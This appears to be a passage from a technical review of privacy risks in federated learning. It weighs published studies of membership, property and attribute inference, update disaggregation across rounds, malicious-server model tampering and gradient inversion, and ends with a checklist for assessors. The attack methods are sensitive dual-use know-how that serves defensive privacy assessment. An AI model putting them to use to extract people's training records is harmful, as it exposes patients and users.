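The aggregate averages NB records, so it behaves like the hospital's published averages with NB in place of n. If gradients vary independently in d* directions, an attacker who knows the population's gradients exactly has a signal-to-noise ratio of √(d*/(NB)). The table uses d* = 10,000, B = 32 and a single round.

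| Participants (N) | One record's share | Signal-to-noise ratio | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/320 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 100 | 1/3,200 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 1/32,000 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.57% |
| 10,000 | 1/320,000 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.18% |

Real training takes many rounds, and an attacker can combine the evidence from them. If a record takes part in 100 rounds and the other gradients vary independently from round to round, the ratio is ten times as high. A record among 1,000 participants would then be about as exposed as one among ten participants in a single round.

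The share of 1/(NB) is only a rough guide to FedAvg, where each participant takes many steps before sending anything. It also assumes batches of equal size. Under McMahan and colleagues' weighting, every record counts equally, but if a server gives all participants equal weight, a record on a phone with 10 records counts 100 times as much as one on a phone with 1,000.

### Experiments with two to five participants

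Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, tested how well one participant could identify the others' training images. The participants trained an image classifier for CIFAR-100, and each held 30,000 images. Training pushes the gradient of the loss on each training image, or member, towards zero, so the attacker computed this gradient for a given image at several points in training. A neural network, trained on 15,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members, then used these gradients to predict whether the image was a member.

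*CERBERUS* (Naseri, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test of two attacks on a system in which organisations jointly train a model to predict the next security event on a computer. In the first attack, which Nasr and colleagues had also designed, a participant deliberately sends updates that raise the model's loss on a record. If another participant is training on that record, their updates push the loss back down. The second attack trains a classifier to recognise members using artificially generated data.

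The table gives the accuracy of each attack, with 50% as guessing.

| Participants | Nasr and colleagues, images | Naseri and colleagues, loss-raising attack | Naseri and colleagues, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0% | 78% | 75% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 72% | 69% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 58% | not reported |
| 5 | 67.2% | 54% | not reported |

The overall decline is clear, but small differences between rows may not be meaningful. In another experiment with the same model and four participants, Nasr and colleagues measured 73.1% accuracy instead of 76.7%.

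Naseri and colleagues concluded that their system should not generally be vulnerable to attack, because it would usually involve many organisations. An attack accuracy of 54% is weak support for this conclusion without a true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

The attacks also weakened faster than expected from averaging alone. With five participants instead of two, the attacker faces four others instead of one. If each has the same amount of data, the signal-to-noise ratio should halve. But if the attack scores follow bell curves of equal width, the accuracies imply that the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 0.9 on images, and from about 1.5 to 0.2 for the loss-raising attack.

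Part of the decline may have come from a weaker attacker rather than from better protection of the other participants' records. Naseri and colleagues pooled all the security events and divided them at random among the organisations, so the attacking organisation's share of the data fell from a half to a fifth. Its influence on the model probably shrank too, which matters because the attack works by disturbing the training.

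### Experiments with up to thirty participants

In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied property inference with 4 to 30 participants, to match proposed collaborations between hospitals or research institutes. The attacker tried to identify which aggregate updates included a batch with a certain trait. Only the attacker and one other participant had data with that trait.

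The participants trained a model on photographs of faces to recognise gender or smiling, while the attacker looked for batches that showed Black people or people in sunglasses. With two participants, the attack's AUC was 1.0. The AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants, but fell as more joined.

On restaurant and business reviews, the attacker tried to detect whether a particular author had written the reviews in a batch. For some authors, the AUC hardly fell even with 30 participants. Melis and colleagues think these authors used unusual combinations of words. As with the phone keyboard, a non-zero gradient for a word reveals that somebody used it. Averaging shrinks that gradient but does not hide it if nobody else used the word. A share of 1/(NB) therefore gives little protection to a participant whose data affect parameters that the other participants' data do not.

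Aggregation does help for more common words. In a two-participant test on healthcare reviews, Melis and colleagues called a review a member if all its words appeared in the same batch. This rule found every member, but precision fell from 0.92 with batches of 32 reviews to 0.62 with batches of 512, because a larger batch is more likely to contain all the words of a non-member review by chance. Sixteen participants with batches of 32 also contribute 512 reviews to each aggregate, so precision should fall by a similar amount if their reviews are similar.

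An attacker who detects a trait in the aggregate may still not know whose data it came from. Melis and colleagues point out that other information can sometimes reveal whose it was. For example, if photographs of someone first appear just after a new participant joins, the newcomer is the obvious source.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Find a Scapegoat*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the number of participants from 8 to 30 on hospital records from Texas, with one malicious participant who sent specially designed updates. Attack accuracy fell overall as the number of participants grew, which they attribute to the malicious update's smaller share of the aggregate. The result is therefore mainly evidence that one attacker has less influence in a larger group, and is weaker evidence about an attacker who only observes.

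In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) attacked only the finished model, which ten participants had trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each. Their attack lowers an image's resolution in steps and measures how quickly the model loses confidence, since confidence tends to fall faster on members. It had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for an attack based on loss. The AUC was similar for every participant's images, ranging from 0.86 to 0.89.

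This is good evidence that ten participants can be too few to prevent attacks, even by an attacker who never sees an update. It does not show how much protection federated training gave, because Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not vary the number of participants or attack a centrally trained model for comparison.

### Splitting the data or adding to it

These experiments are hard to compare because adding a participant meant different things in each.

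| Study | Data held as participants are added |
|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Each has 30,000 images, many of which others also hold |
| Melis and colleagues | Participants split a fixed set evenly |
| Naseri and colleagues | Participants split a fixed set at random |

When every participant uses all its records in every round, adding participants reduces each record's share of the aggregate only if it also increases the total number of records. Suppose ten hospitals hold 5,000 records each. Each record makes up 1/50,000 of the aggregate. If 100 hospitals split the same 50,000 records, each hospital has only 500, but a record's share is still 1/50,000. If 90 new hospitals instead join the original ten with 5,000 records each, the share falls to 1/500,000.

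The same problem arises with small batches, though it is less obvious. If every hospital uses 32 records per round, going from 10 to 100 hospitals cuts a record's share of an update from 1/320 to 1/3,200, whether or not the hospitals split a fixed set of records. But a hospital with 500 records uses each one about every 16 rounds, while a hospital with 5,000 does so about every 156 rounds. If the hospitals split a fixed set, each record therefore makes up a tenth as much of an update but is used ten times as often.

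The overlapping images in Nasr and colleagues' experiment also made dilution weaker than it would be among hospitals with separate patients. CIFAR-100 has only 60,000 images, so five participants with 30,000 each must share many of them. An image that three participants hold has about three times as much weight in the aggregate as an image that only one holds.

When a fixed set of records is split among more participants, each local model also trains on fewer records and may overfit them more, while the attacker has less data of its own. Readers can't separate these effects if an experiment reports only the number of participants. To apply the result to a larger system, they need to know the total number of records and how many each participant uses per round.

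### A limit on the information in each round

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, derived an upper limit on how much the aggregate can reveal about one participant's update. They measured this as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the aggregate reduces uncertainty about the update. For one round of FedSGD, one version of the limit is

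I ≤ C · d* / ((N − 1)B) + (d*/2) · log(N / (N − 1))

C is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients, and d* is the number of independent directions in which they vary. With a natural logarithm, the result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

The second term is the exact answer when the updates are Gaussian. In each direction, one participant's update contributes one unit of variance and the others contribute N − 1 units of noise, which gives ½ log(N / (N − 1)) nats. The first term allows for non-Gaussian gradients and shrinks as batches grow. When N is large, the second term is close to d*/(2N), so the whole limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

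The result assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution and that none shares information with the server. If some do share information, the server can subtract their updates, so N must count only the rest. The result also relies on technical assumptions about the gradients that, as Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge, exclude many common neural networks.

The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds a participant joins. If the server picks 100 out of 10,000 participants for each round instead of using everyone, each update is hidden among 100 times fewer others, which raises the limit, but each participant joins 100 times fewer rounds, which lowers it. Over the whole of training, the two effects roughly cancel out in the formula.

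### When a falling limit still permits an attack

Suppose 1,000 participants train a model whose gradients vary in 10,000 directions. The second term alone is

(10,000/2) · log(1,000/999) ≈ 5.0 nats ≈ 7.2 bits

Whether a record was in the training set is at most one bit of information, so the limit is too loose to rule out a perfect membership attack, even before adding the first term or a second round. The second term would fall to one bit with about 7,200 participants and to 0.1 bits with about 72,000. At 0.1 bits, an attacker could still be right up to 68% of the time.

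This does not show that such an attack exists, because the 7.2 bits could concern anything about the participant's update, and most of them may be unrelated to any particular record. But a limit that falls in proportion to 1/N is not evidence of safety until it is well below one bit. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be tiny even if a few participants are completely exposed.

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments with 2 to 50 participants, each with the same amount of data. With more than 20 participants and batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, the aggregate leaked less than 5% of the information in a batch. They estimated that one image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch is more than 2,200 bits, which exceeds the information in a single image. The leakage also fell with more participants when their data came from different distributions, including handwriting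 by different people.

One test on handwritten digits used up to 1,000 participants. With almost no added noise, estimated leakage fell from 0.234% with two participants to 0.046% with 1,000. This is only a fivefold reduction, while the second term of the limit falls by a factor of nearly 700. The leakage may really have levelled off, or the neural network that estimated it may have been unable to measure such small amounts. The 1/N decline therefore has much better support for tens of participants than for thousands.

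### Telling two updates apart

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their test, the server knows that a participant submitted one of two possible updates, x or x′, and has to decide which from the sum over all participants in a single round. The other n participants' updates act as noise. When n is large, this noise roughly follows a bell curve with covariance Σ, and the server's success depends on

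Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

Δ is a signal-to-noise ratio. The server does best when x and x′ differ in directions where the other updates hardly vary.

The experiments used two datasets divided among 100 participants, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. The server simulated 25,000 updates to learn how updates usually vary, then searched thousands of them for the pair that was easiest to tell apart. On census records, with a model of only 210 parameters, it could keep both its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5%. Its error rates were even lower on handwritten digits, with a model of 7,850 parameters. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 made little difference.

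Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the number of parameters, d. If a participant could send any update up to a certain size, Δ for the easiest pair would be at least 2√(d/n). The table shows how many other participants would be needed to lower this minimum to 1 (an AUC of 0.76) or to 0.2 (an AUC of 0.56).

| Parameters | Other participants for Δ = 1 | Other participants for Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
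| 210 | 840 | 21,000 |
| 7,850 | 31,400 | 785,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 million | 100 million |

Few systems could combine 100 million updates in one round, so by this standard, other participants' updates would almost never hide an individual update to a large model.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because in both analyses protection depends on the size of the model relative to the number of participants. Elkordy and colleagues keep the model fixed and emphasise that leakage falls as N grows, while Ngo and colleagues emphasise that N is usually far smaller than d. Elkordy and colleagues also use d*, the number of directions in which gradients vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. They consider typical updates, while Ngo and colleagues look for the worst case.

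The choice between an average and a worst case matters most for unusual participants. Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which three participants' updates are all zero in places where a fourth participant's is not. An attacker can then identify the fourth update with certainty, so the other three can't provide differential privacy. Elkordy and colleagues consider this unlikely when everyone's data come from the same distribution, but the example of review authors with distinctive words shows that something similar can happen when people's data differ.

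The test by Ngo and colleagues is still much easier than ordinary membership inference. A server rarely has exactly two candidates for a participant's whole update, and two updates from unrelated data differ far more than two updates that differ in one record. Each participant in the census experiment held about 300 records. If updates behaved like simple averages, replacing one record would produce a Δ about 17 (√300) times smaller than replacing all of them, so the Δ of about 5 that corresponds to the error rates on census records would fall to roughly 0.3.

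Secure aggregation can therefore hide most of a participant's individual records fairly well even when it fails to hide the participant's update as a whole. A phone whose records all concern its owner needs the stronger protection of having its whole update hidden. For a hospital with 100,000 patients, the risk to one patient may matter more, and the hospital's other records help to hide that patient.

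### Thousands of participants and differential privacy

Little direct evidence exists on attacks against the aggregate when thousands of people take part. Melis and colleagues note that some federated systems involve thousands or millions of users, far more than the 30 in their largest experiment. The theory suggests that a typical record will leave a very faint trace in one update at that scale, but this is less certain for unusual participants or large models trained for many rounds.

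Having many participants also helps by making participant-level differential privacy practical, which protects a participant's entire dataset instead of a single record. In the usual method, the server scales down any update longer than a limit S, so that no participant can change the sum of the updates by more than S, and then adds random noise in proportion to S. The noise in the sum does not have to increase with the number of participants, N. When the server divides by N, the noise in the average therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the useful part stays about the same size.

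Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, the limit is S = 1, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each parameter of the sum. The total length of the noise is then about √10,000, or 100. Averaging over 30 participants reduces it to about 3.3, which is still more than three times the greatest possible length of the average update. With 1,000 participants it is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. A small group would have to accept very noisy training or a much weaker guarantee.

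Experiments are consistent with this calculation. Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier with participant-level differential privacy, but the classifier did not converge with any number of participants up to 30. They believe the method needs at least thousands of participants to give reasonable accuracy. Naseri and colleagues had the same problem with the few organisations in their membership inference tests.

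In a separate experiment on sabotage, Naseri and colleagues trained a model with participant-level differential privacy (ε = 3.8) among roughly 3,700 organisations, 1% of which were trying to corrupt it. Its accuracy was 55%, compared with 73% for a model with the same proportion of attackers and no defence. Having thousands of participants therefore made training possible, but the loss of accuracy was still large.

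The benefit also depends on how the noise is scaled. In their test with 1,000 participants, Elkordy and colleagues limited the length of the combined update and scaled the noise to that limit instead of to one participant's share. The noise therefore did not shrink as participants joined, and at ε = 10 the model's accuracy was below 50%. This result does not show that 1,000 participants are too few for participant-level differential privacy.

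A group of 30 hospitals could instead use record-level differential privacy, which protects individual patients and depends more on the number of records than on the number of hospitals. Melis and colleagues point out that this limits membership inference but does not prevent property inference. An attacker might be unable to tell whether one patient's file was in the training data, but could still learn that a hospital treats unusually many patients with a particular disease.

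## Recognising when more participants do not protect

Other participants' data reduce a record's share of each update to about 1/(NB), but this protects the record only if the server follows the protocol and the attacker sees only aggregate updates and cannot isolate individual ones by comparing rounds. If any of these conditions fails, one participant among a million may be nearly as exposed as someone who trains alone with the server.

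### When individual updates are visible

Without secure aggregation, the server and anyone else who can read the messages can see each participant's update separately. A record's share of that update is 1/B regardless of the number of participants, N, so only the participant's other records help to hide it.

In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could learn by intercepting one participant's messages. The participants trained a model to predict a number, such as a person's income. The attacker already knew that number and everything in the participant's records except one attribute, which had two possible values.

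The attack works best with a model that closely fits this participant's data. The simplest choice is the last model that the participant sent back. The attacker runs the standard attribute attack on it, keeping the value that gives the smaller error. For a linear model, Diana and colleagues proved that

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E/θ²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the participant's records and θ is how much the attribute changes the prediction. If smoking changes a predicted dose by 15 milligrams and the typical error is 3 milligrams (E = 9), the attacker is right about at least 84% of the records. The number of participants does not appear in the formula.

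They also tested an active server, which sends the participant a version of the participant's own model instead of the average model. That model then fits the participant's data more and more closely. The table shows accuracy on three datasets, with the active attack running for 50 extra rounds.

| Predicted number | Participants | Hidden attribute | Earlier passive attack | New passive attack | Active attack |
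|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical charges | 2 | Smoking | 87.3% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Income, Louisiana | 10 | Gender | 60.4% | 75.3% | 94.3% |
| Income, whole US | 51 | Gender | 55.0% | 55.8% | 78.1% |

Attack accuracy fell from the top row to the bottom, but the number of participants is probably not the reason. The average participant held about 670 records in the first dataset, 1,600 in the second and 6,500 in the third. Diana and colleagues found that, within the third dataset, participants with fewer records were more exposed because the model overfitted their data more easily.

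Some of this success may be population inference, since the experiments had no imputation baseline. The researchers also split the Louisiana records in a way that strengthened the link between gender and income within each participant's data, and the attacks improved as that link grew stronger. The rise from 55.8% to 78.1% on the US data is better evidence of leakage from the participant's own data, because the records stayed the same and only the model's fit to them changed.

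More local training did not reliably protect against inference attacks. With five passes through the data per round, the earlier passive attack did no better than guessing, but the new attack was about as accurate as before.

### When the attacker can separate aggregates across rounds

Secure aggregation hides individual updates within a round, but training takes many rounds, and the participants usually change between them. Suppose three participants always send the values 5, 7 and 4, and a different pair takes part in each of three rounds. The server sees the sums 12, 11 and 9. It can't recover the individual values from any one sum, but it can from all three. For example, the first participant's value is (12 + 9 − 11)/2 = 5.

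Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, applied this idea to model updates. The calculation requires a list of who took part in each round. They assumed that the server had no such list but did have maintenance logs of how often each device had trained in every ten rounds. They used the logs and the summed updates to reconstruct the list, then recovered each participant's update.

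In simulations with 1,024 participants, a tenth of whom joined each round, the attack reconstructed the whole list from 2,048 rounds but none of it from 1,024. When a fifth joined each round, it needed 5,120 rounds. It also needed more rounds when the logs were less detailed. Having more participants therefore still gives some protection, because the server needs at least as many rounds as participants, but this only delays an attacker who can keep observing rounds.

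Once the server has separated the updates, the other participants no longer hide any one participant's data. Lam and colleagues tried to reconstruct images when each participant had trained on a single image. Reconstruction quality, measured in decibels (higher is closer to the original), fell from 36.5 with one participant to 18.8 with two and 6.1 with 32. When they separated the updates before reconstructing the images, quality returned to the single-participant level.

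In most of these experiments, the server also kept the model fixed so that each participant's update would change little between rounds, which breaks the third condition as well as the second. Lam and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the server followed the protocol, with 100 participants and 200 rounds of FedAvg. They varied the number of records, the batch size and the number of passes, but the results depended almost entirely on how many training steps each participant took per round.

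| Local steps per round | Share of the participation list recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 30% to 52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

With more steps, a participant's updates vary too much from round to round for the equations to work. Even with few steps, the attack usually failed when the learning rate was ten times higher. It would therefore probably fail against McMahan and colleagues' 300-step example of FedAvg, unless the server held the model fixed.

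But an attacker may not need the whole update. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, tried to find out which participants held a particular record. The attacker is the server, which follows the protocol and knows who took part in each round because it normally chooses them. It uses similar data of its own to learn a score that tends to be higher for updates computed with the record than for those computed without it.

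The score is a weighted sum of the update's parameters, so the score of an aggregate is the sum of the participants' scores. The server can therefore solve for one number per participant instead of thousands, which makes errors less likely.

The main experiments had 50 participants, with ten joining each of 300 rounds. Five of the 50 held the record. The attack reached an F1 of up to 0.86, whereas labelling every participant as a holder would give 0.18. The attack generally needed about two rounds per participant to reach its full accuracy.

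Attack accuracy fell when Kerkouche and colleagues raised the number of participants from 50 to 200. Some of that decline might disappear with more training, because 300 rounds is fewer than two per participant when there are 200. Attack accuracy also fell when participants had more data, and in the CIFAR-10 tests each held only 25 or 50 images. These results are strong evidence that secure aggregation can fail to protect participants with very small datasets, but weak evidence about a hospital with 100,000 patients.

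Pasquini and colleagues point out that in very large systems a phone will probably take part only once. The server then has no second round to look for the same participant in. If every participant joins every round, each sum covers the same group, so the server can't separate out any one participant's contribution either. The systems most at risk are between these extremes, such as a few hundred organisations that each join some rounds and miss others.

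Even in a consortium that normally trains together, missing a round can expose a hospital's update. If the other hospitals' updates have changed little, subtracting that round's sum from the previous one gives roughly the missing hospital's update.

### When the server departs from the protocol

Even under secure aggregation, the server supplies the models from which participants compute their updates. In the first attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends the genuine model to one target and an altered model to everyone else. The altered model makes the other participants' updates zero, so the sum equals the target's update however many others take part. The attack would work even if the secure aggregation protocol were perfect.

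The other participants could easily notice that their updates were all zero. A second attack is harder to detect because it relies on only two of the model's parameters, about 0.0007% of the total in the network tested. The server prepares the target's copy so that these two parameters change only if a chosen record, or a very similar one, is in the target's batch. They never change in anyone else's copy, so any change to them in the participants' summed updates must have come from the target.

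On three image datasets, this membership test was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128. It never missed a member, and the chosen record was in the batch in half of the tests, so the false positive rate was about 2%. If only 1% of the tested records were members, about a third of the records it flagged as members would be correct. The attack made more mistakes with larger batches, which were more likely to contain an image similar to the chosen one. A larger target batch therefore gave some protection, but a larger number of participants did not.

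Participants can defend themselves by checking that they all received the same model. They normally communicate only through the server, so they need digital signatures to stop it from altering their messages undetected. The check prevents the server from targeting one participant with a different model, but the server could still send the same malicious model to everyone.

Kerkouche and colleagues consider active attacks less likely than passive ones, because participants can detect or prevent them and a server that is caught may lose its reputation. This argument is reasonable when the participants are a consortium of hospitals that can inspect each other's software. It is weaker for a phone app if the same company runs the server and writes the software that would do the checking.

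### Can an attacker reconstruct records from a visible update?

In gradient inversion, the attacker tries to recover training records from an update. This risk has already affected decisions about federated learning. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained models to predict whether heart failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended.

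Recent studies disagree about how serious the danger of reconstruction is. Valadi and colleagues found that reconstruction is improbable for modern image models, even from an update computed on a single image. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) that a passive attacker can recover about 95% of the images in ImageNet batches of 128.

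#### Searching for a matching image

Valadi and colleagues tested the most common approach, in which the attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the noise to bring that gradient closer to the real one. If the search succeeds, the noise comes to resemble the training image.

The attacker had several advantages. The participant took only one training step, the attacker knew the correct labels, and the researchers chose images that seemed especially easy to reconstruct. Most tests used a batch of one image.

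| Model | Data | Mode | Recognisable image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, one image | ImageNet | Training | Partly |
| Swin-T, two images | ImageNet | Training | No |
| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T | ImageNet | Training | No |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted for small images | CIFAR-10 | Training | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation before each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Training | Yes |
| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Training | No |
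| ResNet-18, normalisation after each convolution | CIFAR-10 | Inference | Yes |
| Three object detectors | COCO | Training | No |
| YOLOv8-nano, one of those detectors | COCO | Inference | Faintly |

The mode matters because many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside them. In training mode, it uses averages from the current batch, so the gradient depends on the unknown images in a more complicated way. In inference mode, it uses fixed averages, which can make the search for those images easier. Participants normally use training mode, so a successful attack in inference mode may be weak evidence about a real system.

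This kind of attack can succeed without small batches. It worked on ResNet-18 in training mode with batches of 16 images, while a batch of two was enough to protect Swin-T. Model design can therefore matter more than batch size.

A failed search might only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. In 88% to 97% of comparisons for the object detectors in training mode, at least one random step improved the match more than the correct step did, so a search that starts from noise has little to guide it.

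The evidence is less clear for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. In versions adapted for small images, the correct step was nearly always better than the random ones, but the attack failed. The researchers suggest it failed because many different images produce almost the same gradient, though a better search might succeed. On full-size ImageNet images, this check could not distinguish vulnerable models from resistant ones.

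Each setting was tested on only one target, and the attacker had no model of what typical images look like. An earlier attack, GradViT, used a pre-trained network to supply that knowledge and reconstructed full-size images from transformer gradients. Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusion does not cover the small networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

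#### Solving for the records directly

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used a different method on a simpler kind of network. Its first layer is fully connected, so every neuron receives the whole record. Each neuron outputs a nonzero value for some records and zero for the rest.

If only one record x in the batch activates a neuron, the gradient for the neuron's bias is some number c and the gradient for its weights is c · x. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x exactly. For example, if the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3, the record is (2, 5).

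Most neurons respond to several records, so their gradients mix those records' contributions. Earlier attacks could recover a record only if some neuron responded to it alone. The new attack subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the whole gradient, which may leave another neuron with only one unknown record. The attacker can then recover that record too, and repeat the process until no such neurons remain.

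The test used a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, random initial weights and one step of FedSGD. The table gives the average share of records a passive attacker recovered.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
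| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The headline figure for ImageNet is close to the attack's best case. At a batch size of 128, the attack recovered more than 94% of records on only two of the eight datasets, and at 256 it recovered only a small minority of records on every dataset. An active server that altered the first layer could recover over 90% of records from batches of several hundred on many of the datasets.

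*SPEAR++* (2025) reports results that fall between those of these two studies. It also attacks fully connected layers passively, but looks for patterns in the whole gradient instead of recovering records one at a time. On CIFAR-10, with layers of 1,000 neurons, it reconstructed every batch of 65 images, 41% of batches of 100, and no batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons, it reconstructed every batch of 150 but only 7% of batches of 210. A wider layer exposes larger batches because it gives the attacker more equations for the same number of unknown records.

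#### Why the results differ

| | Valadi and colleagues | *SPEAR++* | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Modern image classifiers and detectors, and ResNet-18 | Fully connected, three hidden layers | Fully connected, two layers |
| Training or inference mode | Changes some results | Not varied | Not varied |
| Local steps | One | One in the main tests | One |
| Batch size | Mostly one | 65 to 150 for reliable recovery | 64 to 128 for high recovery on most datasets |
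| Labels | Attacker knows them | Attack does not use them | Attack recovers them |
| Outcome | Mostly no recognisable image | Near-exact copies | Exact copies |

The main difference is in the first layer. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of complete records, so an attacker who can separate the sum recovers the records. Most modern image models begin by applying the same small set of weights to many patches of an image, so the gradient combines different parts of each image as well as different images. *SPEAR++* can attack a fully connected layer deeper in a network, but it recovers that layer's inputs, and the attacker must still work out the original record from them.

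The studies are therefore compatible. Valadi and colleagues excluded direct methods because they often require the server to alter the model, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi left convolutional first layers to future work. The first study is good evidence that a basic search will fail against many current image models, and the other two that a plain, fully connected network can expose a large batch, even to a server that follows the protocol. Developers often use such networks for tabular data, including patient records, so the results on image models would offer little reassurance to a project like the Swedish one.

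When every record in a batch has a different label, an attacker can usually work out the labels from the update, but this becomes harder when several records share one. Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker the labels, so a real search could be harder than in their tests. Repeated labels do not interfere with the direct attack, in which the attacker tries each possible label for a recovered record and keeps the one that reproduces the observed gradient.

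Neither side's main results cover ordinary FedAvg, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did not test it. *SPEAR++* reports that its attack still works with FedAvg and added noise, although it counted less exact copies as successes in those tests. A few local steps may therefore not prevent reconstruction. It is also unclear how well the result for random weights holds later in training.

An update may be unsafe even when reconstruction fails, because membership inference needs far less information. Valadi and colleagues also do not establish whether attributes or other traits remain detectable.

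### What to find out before relying on the number of participants

An assessor can check the three conditions by asking how the system handles updates, participation records and models.

| Fact to obtain | When the number of participants gives little protection |
|---|---|
| Who can read an individual update | The server or an eavesdropper sees it before aggregation |
| The smallest number of updates in one sum, after dropouts | Few remain, or most come from participants who share information with the server |
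| How often each participant takes part, and with whom | The same participants return many times in changing groups |
| Which logs the server keeps | It stores the aggregates along with participation lists or counts |
| How participants check the model they receive | They accept whatever the server sends |
| Who controls the participants' software | The organisation that runs the server can also disable the checks |

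The total number of registered users is not enough to answer any of these questions. A system with a million users might combine only 100 updates per round, or fewer if some of the selected users drop out before the sum is complete.

If the assessor can't establish these facts, the cautious approach is to set N to 1 and assume that the attacker sees each participant's update. The relevant quantities are then the number of records each participant holds, the batch size and the number of local steps. For gradient inversion, the assessor also needs to know the type and width of the first layer, and whether normalisation layers run in training or inference mode while participants train.

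## Finding the records that stay exposed in large training sets

Even if a large training set or many participants protect the typical record, a few records can remain easy to identify. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a million patients and measures a TPR of 0.15% at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack might have the same 0.15% chance of identifying each patient, or it might identify 500 patients every time and do no better than guessing on everyone else. To find out which is true, the hospital has to measure the risk to each record separately, by training many models with and without it.

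### Why accurate models memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model often cannot reach the best possible accuracy without memorising some individual records. He defined how far a model memorises the label of record i as

mem(i) = Pr(correct on i, trained with i) − Pr(correct on i, trained without i)

If a model classifies an unusual scan correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, mem is 0.8. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies that scan correctly has a membership advantage of 0.8 on it. Averaged over all records, mem equals the expected generalisation gap. A gap of one percentage point could mean that the model does slightly better on every training record, or that it has completely memorised one record in a hundred.

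Feldman's argument starts with the many small subgroups in most data, such as bird photographs that share a species, angle and background. In a training set of n records, some subgroups appear only once, and the model may be unable to predict the label of such a record from the others. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising the record is useful because the model will probably encounter similar cases later. If the subgroup is far rarer, memorising the record has almost no benefit. The training algorithm can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds of record to learn the useful ones.

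He turned this into a lower limit on a model's error:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of single-appearance records the model gets wrong)

τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 records and 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only ones from their subgroups, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. A model that failed to memorise these records would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible model, which is about 15% with ten equal classes.

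The table shows how the expected number of records that are alone in their subgroup changes as the training set grows, based on the same distribution.

| Training records | Number of subgroups stays at 50,000 | Subgroups grow in line with records |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8,500 (17%) | 8,500 (17%) |
| 500,000 | 11,900 (2.4%) | 77,000 (15%) |
| 5,000,000 | about 7 | 705,000 (14%) |

If a health service adds more patients of the same kinds to its training set, the number of isolated patients, those with no similar records in the set, rises at first, but eventually nearly every rare patient has similar records there. If it grows by adding new regions and diseases, the share of isolated patients hardly falls and their number rises greatly. Training set size alone therefore doesn't show how many people are exposed because their records are isolated.

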